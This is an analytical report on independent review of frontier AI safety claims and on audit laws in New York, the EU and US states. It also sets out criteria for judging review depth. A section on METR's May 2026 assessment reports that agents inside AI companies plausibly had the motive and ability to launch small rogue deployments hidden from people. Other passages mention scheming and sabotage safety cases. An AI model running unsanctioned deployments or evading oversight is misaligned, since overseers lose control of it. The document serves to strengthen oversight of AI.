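METR reviewed the two reports on Opus 4.6 after Anthropic had released the model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI asked for advice before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI planned to train the model further itself to see whether an attacker could get it to the "High" threshold for biological and chemical or cyber risk, and it asked METR and other outsiders to comment on the method.

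METR (2025) describes a narrow task. METR could only make recommendations about elicitation or additional tests, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days. METR saw a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini instead of gpt-oss-120b. It wasn't asked whether OpenAI should release gpt-oss-120b and offered no opinion on that.

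METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to check ProtocolQA, a test in which a model looks for mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as High. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version. METR also asked OpenAI to train the model on material closer to ProtocolQA, which should make a high score more likely. It further asked OpenAI to separate the tasks a model refused from those it couldn't do. OpenAI acted at least partly on both of these requests.

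By OpenAI's count, it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, perhaps because METR considered one of the urgent ones only partly addressed. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgement and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", which it didn't share. METR could therefore help improve the tests but couldn't check whether the results were below the thresholds. A reviewer of the invented report at least knew that the threshold was 20%.

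OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the completed tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. METR mostly reviewed the argument. It read some transcripts, but they came from o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the final experiments after receiving METR's advice. METR then compared the published paper with its recommendations. The review still had an advantage over the later ones because OpenAI could change the experiments before deciding what they showed.

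### When the reviewer gathers the evidence

METR did its own testing for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, rather than starting from a developer's safety case. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR gained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. It measured the models' abilities with four of its own benchmarks, two from elsewhere and eight open-ended challenges. It also collected incidents of misbehaviour, some of which the companies had reported privately.

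METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if people made a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

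This conclusion is compatible with Anthropic's "very low but not negligible", although it sounds less reassuring. A small rogue deployment that the company could stop would be far less serious than a catastrophe. METR's conclusion is more useful for planning safeguards because it identifies which actions the agents could take. METR also gave little weight to benchmarks of a model's intentions and to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour, which avoids much of the evaluation-awareness problem it had raised in Anthropic's reports.

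METR believes its broad access let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It calls the result the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risk from AI development, though it is judging its own work in a document written for its supporters. Running its own tests puts the project at the fifth depth, but METR still relied on the companies for some facts, including statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look readable. When a reviewer writes its own assessment, someone else should review that assessment too. METR's choice of eight challenges could miss a dangerous ability, just as a developer's choice could.

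### How the reviews compare

The depths in this table are our own judgement.

| Subject of the review | Access | Time | View of the risk or the case | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's scheming case | Public documents | About four person-months | The case has important gaps | 3 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests | Draft paper, training data description, transcripts from o4-mini | Advice limited to what OpenAI could do in 14 business days | No opinion on the release | 3, partly 4 |
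| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Unredacted report, sample data, written answers, one staff interview | About ten weeks | Risk very low | 3, partly 4 |
| Anthropic's 2026 sabotage report | Unredacted report, answers to over two dozen questions | About three weeks | Risk very low but not negligible | 3, partly 4 |
| Anthropic's section on automated R&D | Questionnaire, summary of the follow-up, other private evidence | About seven weeks | Risk very low, but the report's evidence inadequate | 3, partly 4 |
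| AI agents inside four companies | Internal models and private information | Not comparable | Small rogue deployments plausible, robust ones not yet | 5, partly 4 |

The times for METR's reviews of Anthropic are calendar time, so they can't be compared directly with person-months, but access to the developer seems to save reviewers a lot of work. Barrett and colleagues spent part of their four months writing descriptions of the system and its hazards that DeepMind may already have had. They suggest that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. METR could settle some of its doubts by messaging Anthropic, but it often had to take the reply on trust, and readers have to trust METR about replies that Anthropic didn't publish.

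The team with the least access wrote the most critical review, partly because the teams were answering different questions. Barrett and colleagues asked whether DeepMind's argument was good enough to support a deployment decision. METR asked the same about Anthropic's arguments, but it also asked whether the risk was in fact low, and used evidence from elsewhere to decide. In the section on automated R&D, METR concluded that the risk was low but that Anthropic's argument for this was poor.

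METR's grading scale can hide flaws in a developer's argument when METR agrees with the conclusion. It calls an issue "critical" only if the issue is severe enough to make METR significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. If METR already believes the conclusion for other reasons, a serious flaw in the argument gets the milder label "significant". METR acknowledges that it would probably have rated some issues with the R&D section as critical if it had lacked outside evidence and Anthropic had supplied too little of its own. The three reviews of Anthropic's reports list no critical issues, so a reader who counted only those could easily conclude that the arguments were sound. Grading the argument separately from the conclusion would prevent this. METR's tables have separate columns for analytical rigour and agreement, but the grade for rigour also depends on the effect on the conclusion.

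### Whether the reviews made a difference

A sceptic could argue that the reviews achieved little. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion all three times, and OpenAI reached its own conclusion about gpt-oss. No reviewer reported that their findings had led a developer to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Anthropic could also revise its reports after seeing METR's drafts. A developer could then advertise the agreement, while the objections would reach only the few people who read a long PDF.

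However, the record of agreement is weak evidence that the reviewers were lenient. If the models really did pose very little risk, strict and credulous reviewers would both have agreed with Anthropic. Telling them apart by their verdicts would require giving them a report with a false conclusion. For now, their reasons are more informative. METR wrote that it would probably reject Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's own evidence, which a credulous reviewer would have had no reason to write, and it did so even though Anthropic could veto publication.

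The reviews also changed what the developers claimed or measured. Anthropic corrected its account of the training pressure on its model's reasoning, and OpenAI reran a biology test that had inflated scores. Barrett and colleagues showed that DeepMind's conclusion about performance on certain tests doesn't extend safely to a model with tools and wide access inside Google. These changes matter to anyone who relies on the same argument for a more capable model. For example, Anthropic's survey method might have done no harm with Opus 4.6 but could hide a real danger in a later model.

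On balance, the reviews were worth doing because they improved the evidence and exposed weak reasoning, but there is no public sign that any of them changed a release. METR's early advice on gpt-oss probably had the best chance of doing so, but even there OpenAI set the scope and kept its thresholds private.

The reviews are also a small and favourable sample. Developers invited most of them, and a company that expects a bad review can avoid asking for one. DeepMind opened its safety case to criticism by publishing it, which other developers can avoid by publishing nothing. Outside review can also lapse easily. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's next risk report, in August 2026, but had not done so when *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) commented on it.

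## What AI laws require of the checker, and how enforcement has gone

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily invited METR to review their work, but some laws now require an outside check. Of these laws, New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, has the best-documented enforcement record. It covers hiring software rather than frontier models. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require companies to carry out and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms.

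### Two readings of the same 32 companies

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates in the city to have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough sign that a tool disadvantages a group. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply with the law, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

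In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, reported on how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The department had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. Both accounts come from firms that earn money from compliance with the law, since DLA Piper is a law firm that advises employers and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, carries out bias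 audits.

The gap between one and 17 mostly reflects a careless reading by the department and a careful one by the Comptroller's staff, so it is not strong evidence for technical review. Both teams worked from the same published documents, and neither account describes the Comptroller's staff testing a hiring tool or recalculating results from an employer's data. The main difference DLA Piper reports is that the department did not use its own Enforcement Workbook, a formal procedure for such reviews, or the experts in the city's technology office.

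The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 17 are only potential violations, one company may account for several of them, and the department didn't agree to investigate them all. If all 17 were real and each belonged to a different company, 53% of the companies broke the law and the department caught at most one violation in 17. Some of the disagreement may have been reasonable, since the trained assessors in the IICARus trial also disagreed on yes-or-no questions that required judgement.

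The department found few problems partly because it waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and lacked the resources to do much more than respond to complaints. But if most complaints never arrive and most reviews miss the problems, a department would see little evidence of even widespread non-compliance.

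The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the technology office and to use interviews, demonstrations of hiring tools and system documentation, which would take its checks beyond the published audits.

### Lawful audits that reveal little

Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, and outsiders can't see how it decided, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Even a simple clerical check that a required audit exists therefore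 depends on knowing how the employer makes its hiring decisions.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months, a total of 116 across 44 reports. Some of them work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning group, but they published their data and code for others to check.

A clerk could have found some of the faults. In 86% of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer first used the tool, which the law requires. In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the group with the highest selection rate. A few tables gave a selection rate that didn't match the number of applicants and the number selected beside it.

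Other faults took more expertise to recognise. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there is too little data from real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Such an audit can have every required table and still not show how the tool treats real people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or no data about its own applicants. A reader usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer without seeing the underlying record.

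In 83% of the audits, some applicants had also not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.0. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave enough detail, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure fell to 28%.

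Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small subset of the faults to breaches of the law. Even a perfect inspector with the workbook and the technology office's help would have had to accept many uninformative audits, because the law doesn't require anyone to judge whether the calculation it requires shows that the tool is fair.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has two procedures for checking certain high-risk AI systems before sale. Under the internal control procedure (Annex VI), the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and confirms that the development process matches the documentation. The provider needs technical judgement to do this, because the requirements include accuracy and robustness, but no outsider has to agree with the result.

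This procedure applies to hiring tools and most of the other high-risk uses the Act lists. The EU therefore requires a much broader examination of a hiring tool than New York City does, but lets the provider carry it out.

Annex VII requires a review by a notified body, the kind of organisation that certified PIP's breast implants. This requirement applies to some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, mainly when the provider has not fully applied recognised standards. The notified body reviews the technical documentation and can examine the training and test data where necessary. It can require more evidence or further tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. It can examine the trained model only after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient.

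These powers go well beyond the duties that the EU court recognised in the PIP case. But the notified body has to run its own tests only if it is dissatisfied with the provider's, so a reviewer who accepts a persuasive but mistaken report will never have to run them.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Companies whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate them, and can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice (2025). Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their models alongside their own staff. A company can do without the outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as a suitable earlier one, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Under the first exception, the company's own assessment helps decide whether anyone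 independent will test the model, a weakness that ISO 26262 avoids in its rule for hazard analyses.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if those are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model through an interface or its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers allow a review at any of the five depths, but the Commission doesn't have to use them on every model. It could use weaker methods than it has available, as New York's department did.

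### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires certain frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though it can lawfully report that none were. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to compare the published summary with the test results.

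New York State's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act does not require developers to hire an outside auditor.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further, requiring frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026) compares AI auditors with accounting firms and describes their job as verifying that a company is following its safety protocols and the law. The group gave lawmakers input on the bill's wording, so its description is a reasonable guide to what the bill's supporters expected. An auditor could verify compliance well without judging whether the protocols are any good.

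California has passed laws regulating AI auditors but does not yet require audits. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which the state recognises expert auditors as "independent verification organisations". AB 1405 requires everyone who sells certain AI audits to register with the state from 2029. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not check their own earlier work or have interests that could impair their objectivity. They must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must give its scope, results and evidence.

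These rules should make AI audits easier to trust and re-examine, but they cover a narrow kind of audit. According to Mondaq, they apply to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. These closely resemble the audits of control systems that Power criticised. An earlier version of SB 813 had a broader definition that also covered assessing an AI system against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis.

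Neither law requires developers to commission an audit, but having one can reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. This gives developers a reason to seek audits, but it also makes the depth of those audits more important, because a developer that wanted only the legal benefit would prefer the cheapest audit that qualified.

### The White House accord and the FRONTIER Act

Leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for outside auditors. The accord sets no standard for what the auditors must examine or how they should reach a conclusion, so a company could satisfy it with anything from an inspection of its paperwork to months of independent testing.

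Congress is considering a much more detailed proposal. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill would create two kinds of outside check.

The first applies to developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The auditor would have access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for this. It would report any material departures from the framework and assess the company's internal controls.

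For this first check, the auditor would often need technical skill and access to the underlying record. For example, if a framework commits the developer to test a model's hacking ability with and without tools, the auditor would have to confirm that the tools worked. But the auditor would not have to decide whether those tests were enough to show the model was safe. A developer could pass by keeping modest commitments, although the bill would also have the government set minimum requirements for frameworks.

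The second check covers adequacy. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to continuously assess whether the framework, governance and safeguards were adequate. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at least every six months. It would see unredacted material and have to disclose any important limits on its access. The bill thus separates compliance from adequacy, much as ISO 26262 separates an audit of the process from an assessment of the product.

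The bill's definition of "adequate" may be hard to apply, because it requires safeguards to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could agree on every test result and on the probability of a disaster, but still reach opposite conclusions because they value faster medical research or higher economic growth differently. Expertise in AI testing doesn't settle that disagreement. A limit on the risk itself, such as the one-in-ten-million annual chance in Buhl and colleagues' example, would give the verifier a more technical question.

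Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, argues that AI changes too quickly for Congress to write testing methods into law. The bill would instead let competing organisations propose their own methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved proved inadequately safeguarded. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before anything exposed the mistake, as the Nimrod's dangerous duct went unnoticed for decades. To judge verifiers sooner, the government would need to re-examine a sample of approved models.

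Verifiers could also become too cautious. The bill protects a verifier that identified the relevant weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. A verifier could therefore protect its licence by listing every weakness it could think of, which would make it harder for the government to find the serious ones.

If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Fathom wants the government to have the power to act earlier, while a weakness can still be corrected.

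The bill would also prevent states from imposing new duties on AI developers for auditing, transparency about catastrophic risk, or incident reporting, which could limit state experiments with stricter audits. Rep. Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill's plan for outside safety reviews.

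### Who checks what

The table compares the rules by what they require, which may differ from what a checker does in practice.

| Rule | Who checks | What they may see | Must they judge whether the system or safeguards are adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | An independent auditor | Data on real applicants or test data | No, they calculate selection rates and ratios |
| EU AI Act, Annex VI | The provider | Its own records | Yes, but no outsider has to agree |
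| EU AI Act, Annex VII | A notified body | Documentation, data where necessary, the trained model as a last resort | Yes, against the Act's requirements |
| EU Code of Practice | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | The model | They test for systemic risks, and the company decides whether the risk is acceptable |
| EU Commission's powers | The Commission or experts it appoints | Documents, the model, source code | Only if it opens an evaluation |
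| California's SB 53 | No compulsory outside auditor | Not applicable | No |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A registered auditor, if the company wants an audit | Whatever the company agrees to | No, the audit covers controls needed for legal compliance |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office, with no compulsory outside auditor | Frameworks and incident reports | No outside auditor has to |
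| Illinois' SB 315 | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | What the law's access rules allow | Probably not, if the audit covers only compliance |
| White House accord | An outside auditor | Not specified | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act bill, compliance audit | An independent auditor, yearly | All records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | No, only whether the developer followed its framework |
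| FRONTIER Act bill, verification | A licensed verifier, reporting at least every six months | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Yes |

Under these rules, a more independent checker doesn't necessarily do a deeper check. New York City requires an independent person to do a narrow calculation, while Annex VI requires the company that wants to sell the system to make a broad technical judgement. Only Annex VII and the proposed federal verification clearly require an outsider to judge whether the protections are adequate, and Annex VII doesn't apply to frontier models as such.

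### California's proposals in November 2026

Nine days after signing the two audit laws, Newsom ordered the state to put them into effect faster. The state must publish the criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and finish the main work on the auditor registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. In the order, Newsom also asked whether frontier developers should have auditors on site and whether outsiders should verify their safety filings. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) adds that the state's expert advisory group would consider standards for an adequate audit.

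Newsom released the recommendations on November 18. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they propose having the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and having companies undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. This would be a large change from SB 53, because the checker would test the model and compare the developer with the state's standard instead of its own. The governor's announcement does not list on-site auditors among the main proposals, although testing throughout training would require close and frequent access.

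CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports further recommendations. The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of auditors who lack enough independence or technical expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them, and would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. None of this is law yet, but legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7.

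### Whether to require disclosure first

SB 53 follows a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies then check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers set detailed rules too early, they may entrench bad ones, but if they wait, serious harm may come first. Disclosure gives them evidence to write better rules. The report describes SB 53 as a first step and recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation. Several people who worked on the report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the subject: one writer is now at Anthropic, an adviser is at OpenAI, and another writer is at the California office that handles SB 53's incident reports.

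Local Law 144 gives their argument some support. New York City required audits before anyone had agreed on a good way to measure bias in hiring tools, and wrote a simple ratio into its rules. Employers and auditors then built their work around that ratio, even where it meant very little. A law that made every frontier developer pass a particular test in 2026 could have a similar result, since even respected tests can go uncorrected for a long time, as SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath did.

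Critics reply that a developer's disclosures are poor evidence if nobody checks them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the public can't expect the industry to "grade its own homework". The earlier cases partly support her objection. A summary of Anthropic's staff survey would not have shown that one person never directly answered the question, and a published score of 12% would not have shown the 45 broken runs. Lawmakers who relied on such disclosures could base rules on the same mistakes.

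The promised verification may also come late or never. New York's department had the authority to look for violations without waiting for a complaint, but rarely did. Developers also have more influence over a law that is years from taking effect than over one already in force. But an early mandate could create demand for audits faster than competent auditors can be trained, and companies would hire whoever was available. Evaluators seem to share the concern about standards, since Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators.

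The disagreement is partly about two separate steps, setting a standard and opening the records. It makes sense to wait before writing a detailed test into law, because nobody yet knows which tests will remain useful. There is much less reason to delay giving a regulator the right to read the transcripts, code and survey answers behind a published report. A regulator that read a random sample of these records could check the disclosures now and learn what a later standard should require. Developers could fairly object on security grounds, since transcripts of dangerous-capability tests may contain dangerous information, but the FRONTIER Act bill already allows for review on the developer's premises and limits on copying. The regulator would also have to use the experts it had, which New York's department did not do.

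## How to tell whether a review was technical and independent

Companies can describe almost any check as an "independent review", and several of the rules above allow this. Outsiders usually see only the reviewer's report, or just a certificate. They can't repeat the review, but they can look for details that a reviewer would struggle to supply without doing the work. As in the Bayesian example, a detail is informative only if a careless reviewer would probably lack it. A respected name doesn't meet that standard, since the Nimrod's independent adviser signed off reports it hadn't read.

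### What the reviewer did

A reviewer who examined more than the developer's report can list the other records they opened, such as transcripts, code or survey answers. A list of the records the developer withheld is just as important, because it shows which errors the reviewer could not have found. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state what the auditor left out and why, including any refusal of access.

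A developer can undermine a review by handing over far more than anyone can read. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A report is therefore more convincing if it explains how the reviewer chose what to read. For example, "We picked 40 of the 100 transcripts at random and read them in full" is more convincing than "we had access to all the transcripts".

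Another good sign is a number in the reviewer's report that the reviewer worked out and the developer didn't. In the invented evaluation report, 12 out of 55 would be such a number, because nobody could have got it without opening the logs. Confirming that 12 out of 100 is 12% only checks the arithmetic. But a reviewer can produce new numbers with little effort by rerunning whichever test is easiest, or by rerunning the developer's script with the broken tool still in place. The reviewer's report should therefore explain why they chose that test and what they changed.

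A finding is specific if it would not fit in a review of another company's safety case. "The documentation could be clearer" would fit in any review, and a reviewer could write it without reading the safety case. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) includes a specific finding, that the lowest answer option in Anthropic's staff survey covered every probability below 50%. Readers also need to know which of the developer's claims each finding affects and how badly, so that they can tell a typing error from a reason to delay a release. Reviewers can look thorough by listing many small, specific criticisms, or please the developer by defining the top severity grade so that almost nothing reaches it, so it helps to read the definitions of the grades before counting the findings.

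An approval is informative only if the review could have ended in rejection. Signs that it could have include criteria the reviewer wrote down before seeing the results, a statement of what would have changed the conclusion, and earlier reviews in which the same people rejected a developer's case. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measures and pass marks in advance, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. Even then, the developer and the reviewer can agree on a pass mark so lenient that any developer would meet it.

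### Who the reviewer was and who controlled the review

The time reviewers spent limits how deep their review can have been. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a person has to read about 75 transcripts to rule out a fault in 5% or more of a benchmark's runs. At ten minutes per transcript, which is optimistic for long runs, that takes 12.5 hours for one benchmark. Someone who spent two days on a safety case with ten benchmarks can't have done this for all of them.

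Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't audit a role for which it has no expert. If the review report lists the reviewers' specialities, readers can see which parts nobody was qualified to check. A firm can still inflate its hours with meetings or put a senior expert's name on a junior's work. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors have to sign their findings.

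Whoever sets the scope of a review can decide its result without influencing any of the findings. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can be right about one system and still mislead readers about the company. For example, the auditor might test a well-protected public product while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards. A developer can also appear to let the reviewer choose freely what to examine while offering only material it has prepared.

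Payment and publication rights show what a reviewer stood to lose by being critical, but a developer can easily keep its influence through other arrangements. It might pay nothing for the review but buy consulting from the same firm, or give up its veto over publication but decide whether the reviewer gets access next time. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also points out that a firm's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design the controls it is reviewing. The review report should therefore cover all dealings between the two organisations, not just the contract for the review.

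### METR's May 2026 review and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its AI. The organisation must assess its AI risks, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. A certification body checks whether it does these things, usually by reading documents, interviewing staff and sampling records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received one from Schellman, the assessment firm that Desai runs.

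The table puts the same questions to METR's review and to a typical certificate.

| Question | METR's review | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reviewer open, and what was missing? | The survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results, but only summaries of the follow-up conversations | The certificate doesn't normally list the records |
| What did the reviewer recalculate or rerun? | METR corrected the survey count and used its own earlier tests of the model, but didn't repeat the survey | The standard doesn't require the certifier to test a model |
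| Are the findings specific, graded and tied to claims? | Yes, with three grades of severity | The public normally sees only that the organisation conforms |
| Could the result have been negative? | Yes, and METR found the report's evidence inadequate | Yes, but the public rarely hears of refusals |
| Who did it, and for how long? | A "small team" over 52 days, with no count of hours | The certificate names the certifier, not the hours |
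| Who controlled scope, money and publication? | METR chose which claims to assess within one section, and Anthropic could veto publication | The organisation proposes the scope, pays, and decides whether to publicise the certificate |

METR does well on the questions about its work and less well on those about control of the review. METR doesn't mention any payment between itself and Anthropic in its account of the review process. Calendar dates are a poor guide to how much work the reviewers did. METR recommends the original version of its review, but readers can compare it with the updated version to see which problems METR expected Anthropic to fix.

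The certifier may have done careful work that a reader of the certificate can't see. But the certifier was checking whether the organisation has a process for managing risk and follows it. A company could run a badly designed staff survey exactly as its procedures required and probably still keep its certificate. This is Power's objection to auditing systems of control. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) accepts that ISO and similar certificates strengthen confidence in particular technical claims. It found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers extends to governance across the company or to compliance with safety frameworks.

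### Planted flaws

The answers to all of these questions depend on what the reviewer chose to write down. A more direct test is to plant known flaws in the material and count how many the reviewer finds, as the *BMJ* did with its test papers.

An outside body could test an AI review by planting a flaw at each depth in a copy of a real evaluation file. It could delete the sample size, change the model version in one document, remove a side claim from the argument, and replace some of the raw logs with logs of runs in which a tool failed. It could also set the token budget so low that only a rerun with a larger budget would reveal what the model can do. A reviewer who finds only the first two flaws has done a clerical check, whatever their qualifications. The test should also include some files with no planted flaws, to count false alarms.

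A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds seven of ten planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 40% to 89% by the Wilson method. The result can still help estimate how many real flaws the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer also reports 14 real flaws. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, those 14 are about 70% of the total, so the file contains about 20 and the reviewer missed about six. Six is probably too low, because people can only plant flaws they have thought of.

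Brundage and colleagues propose an official body to oversee AI auditors, which could run such tests. They suggest it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, and measure how often auditors agree. Planted flaws can also show when auditors agree but are both wrong, because the person who planted a flaw knows it is there.

The main danger of testing reviewers with planted flaws is that somebody relies on the altered file. The test should therefore use a copy, or the organiser should reveal the flaws before anyone makes a decision. Developers shouldn't know where the flaws are, because they could warn a friendly reviewer. Reviewers could learn to recognise a familiar set of flaws, so the organiser could keep changing them. Reviewers could also work harder when they suspect a test, so contracts could allow for tests at any time.

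### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can see how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, and a little internal information | Most of what the company says |
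| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Parts of the system's inner workings, safety cases, samples of logs, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | That nobody has an unknown way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography |

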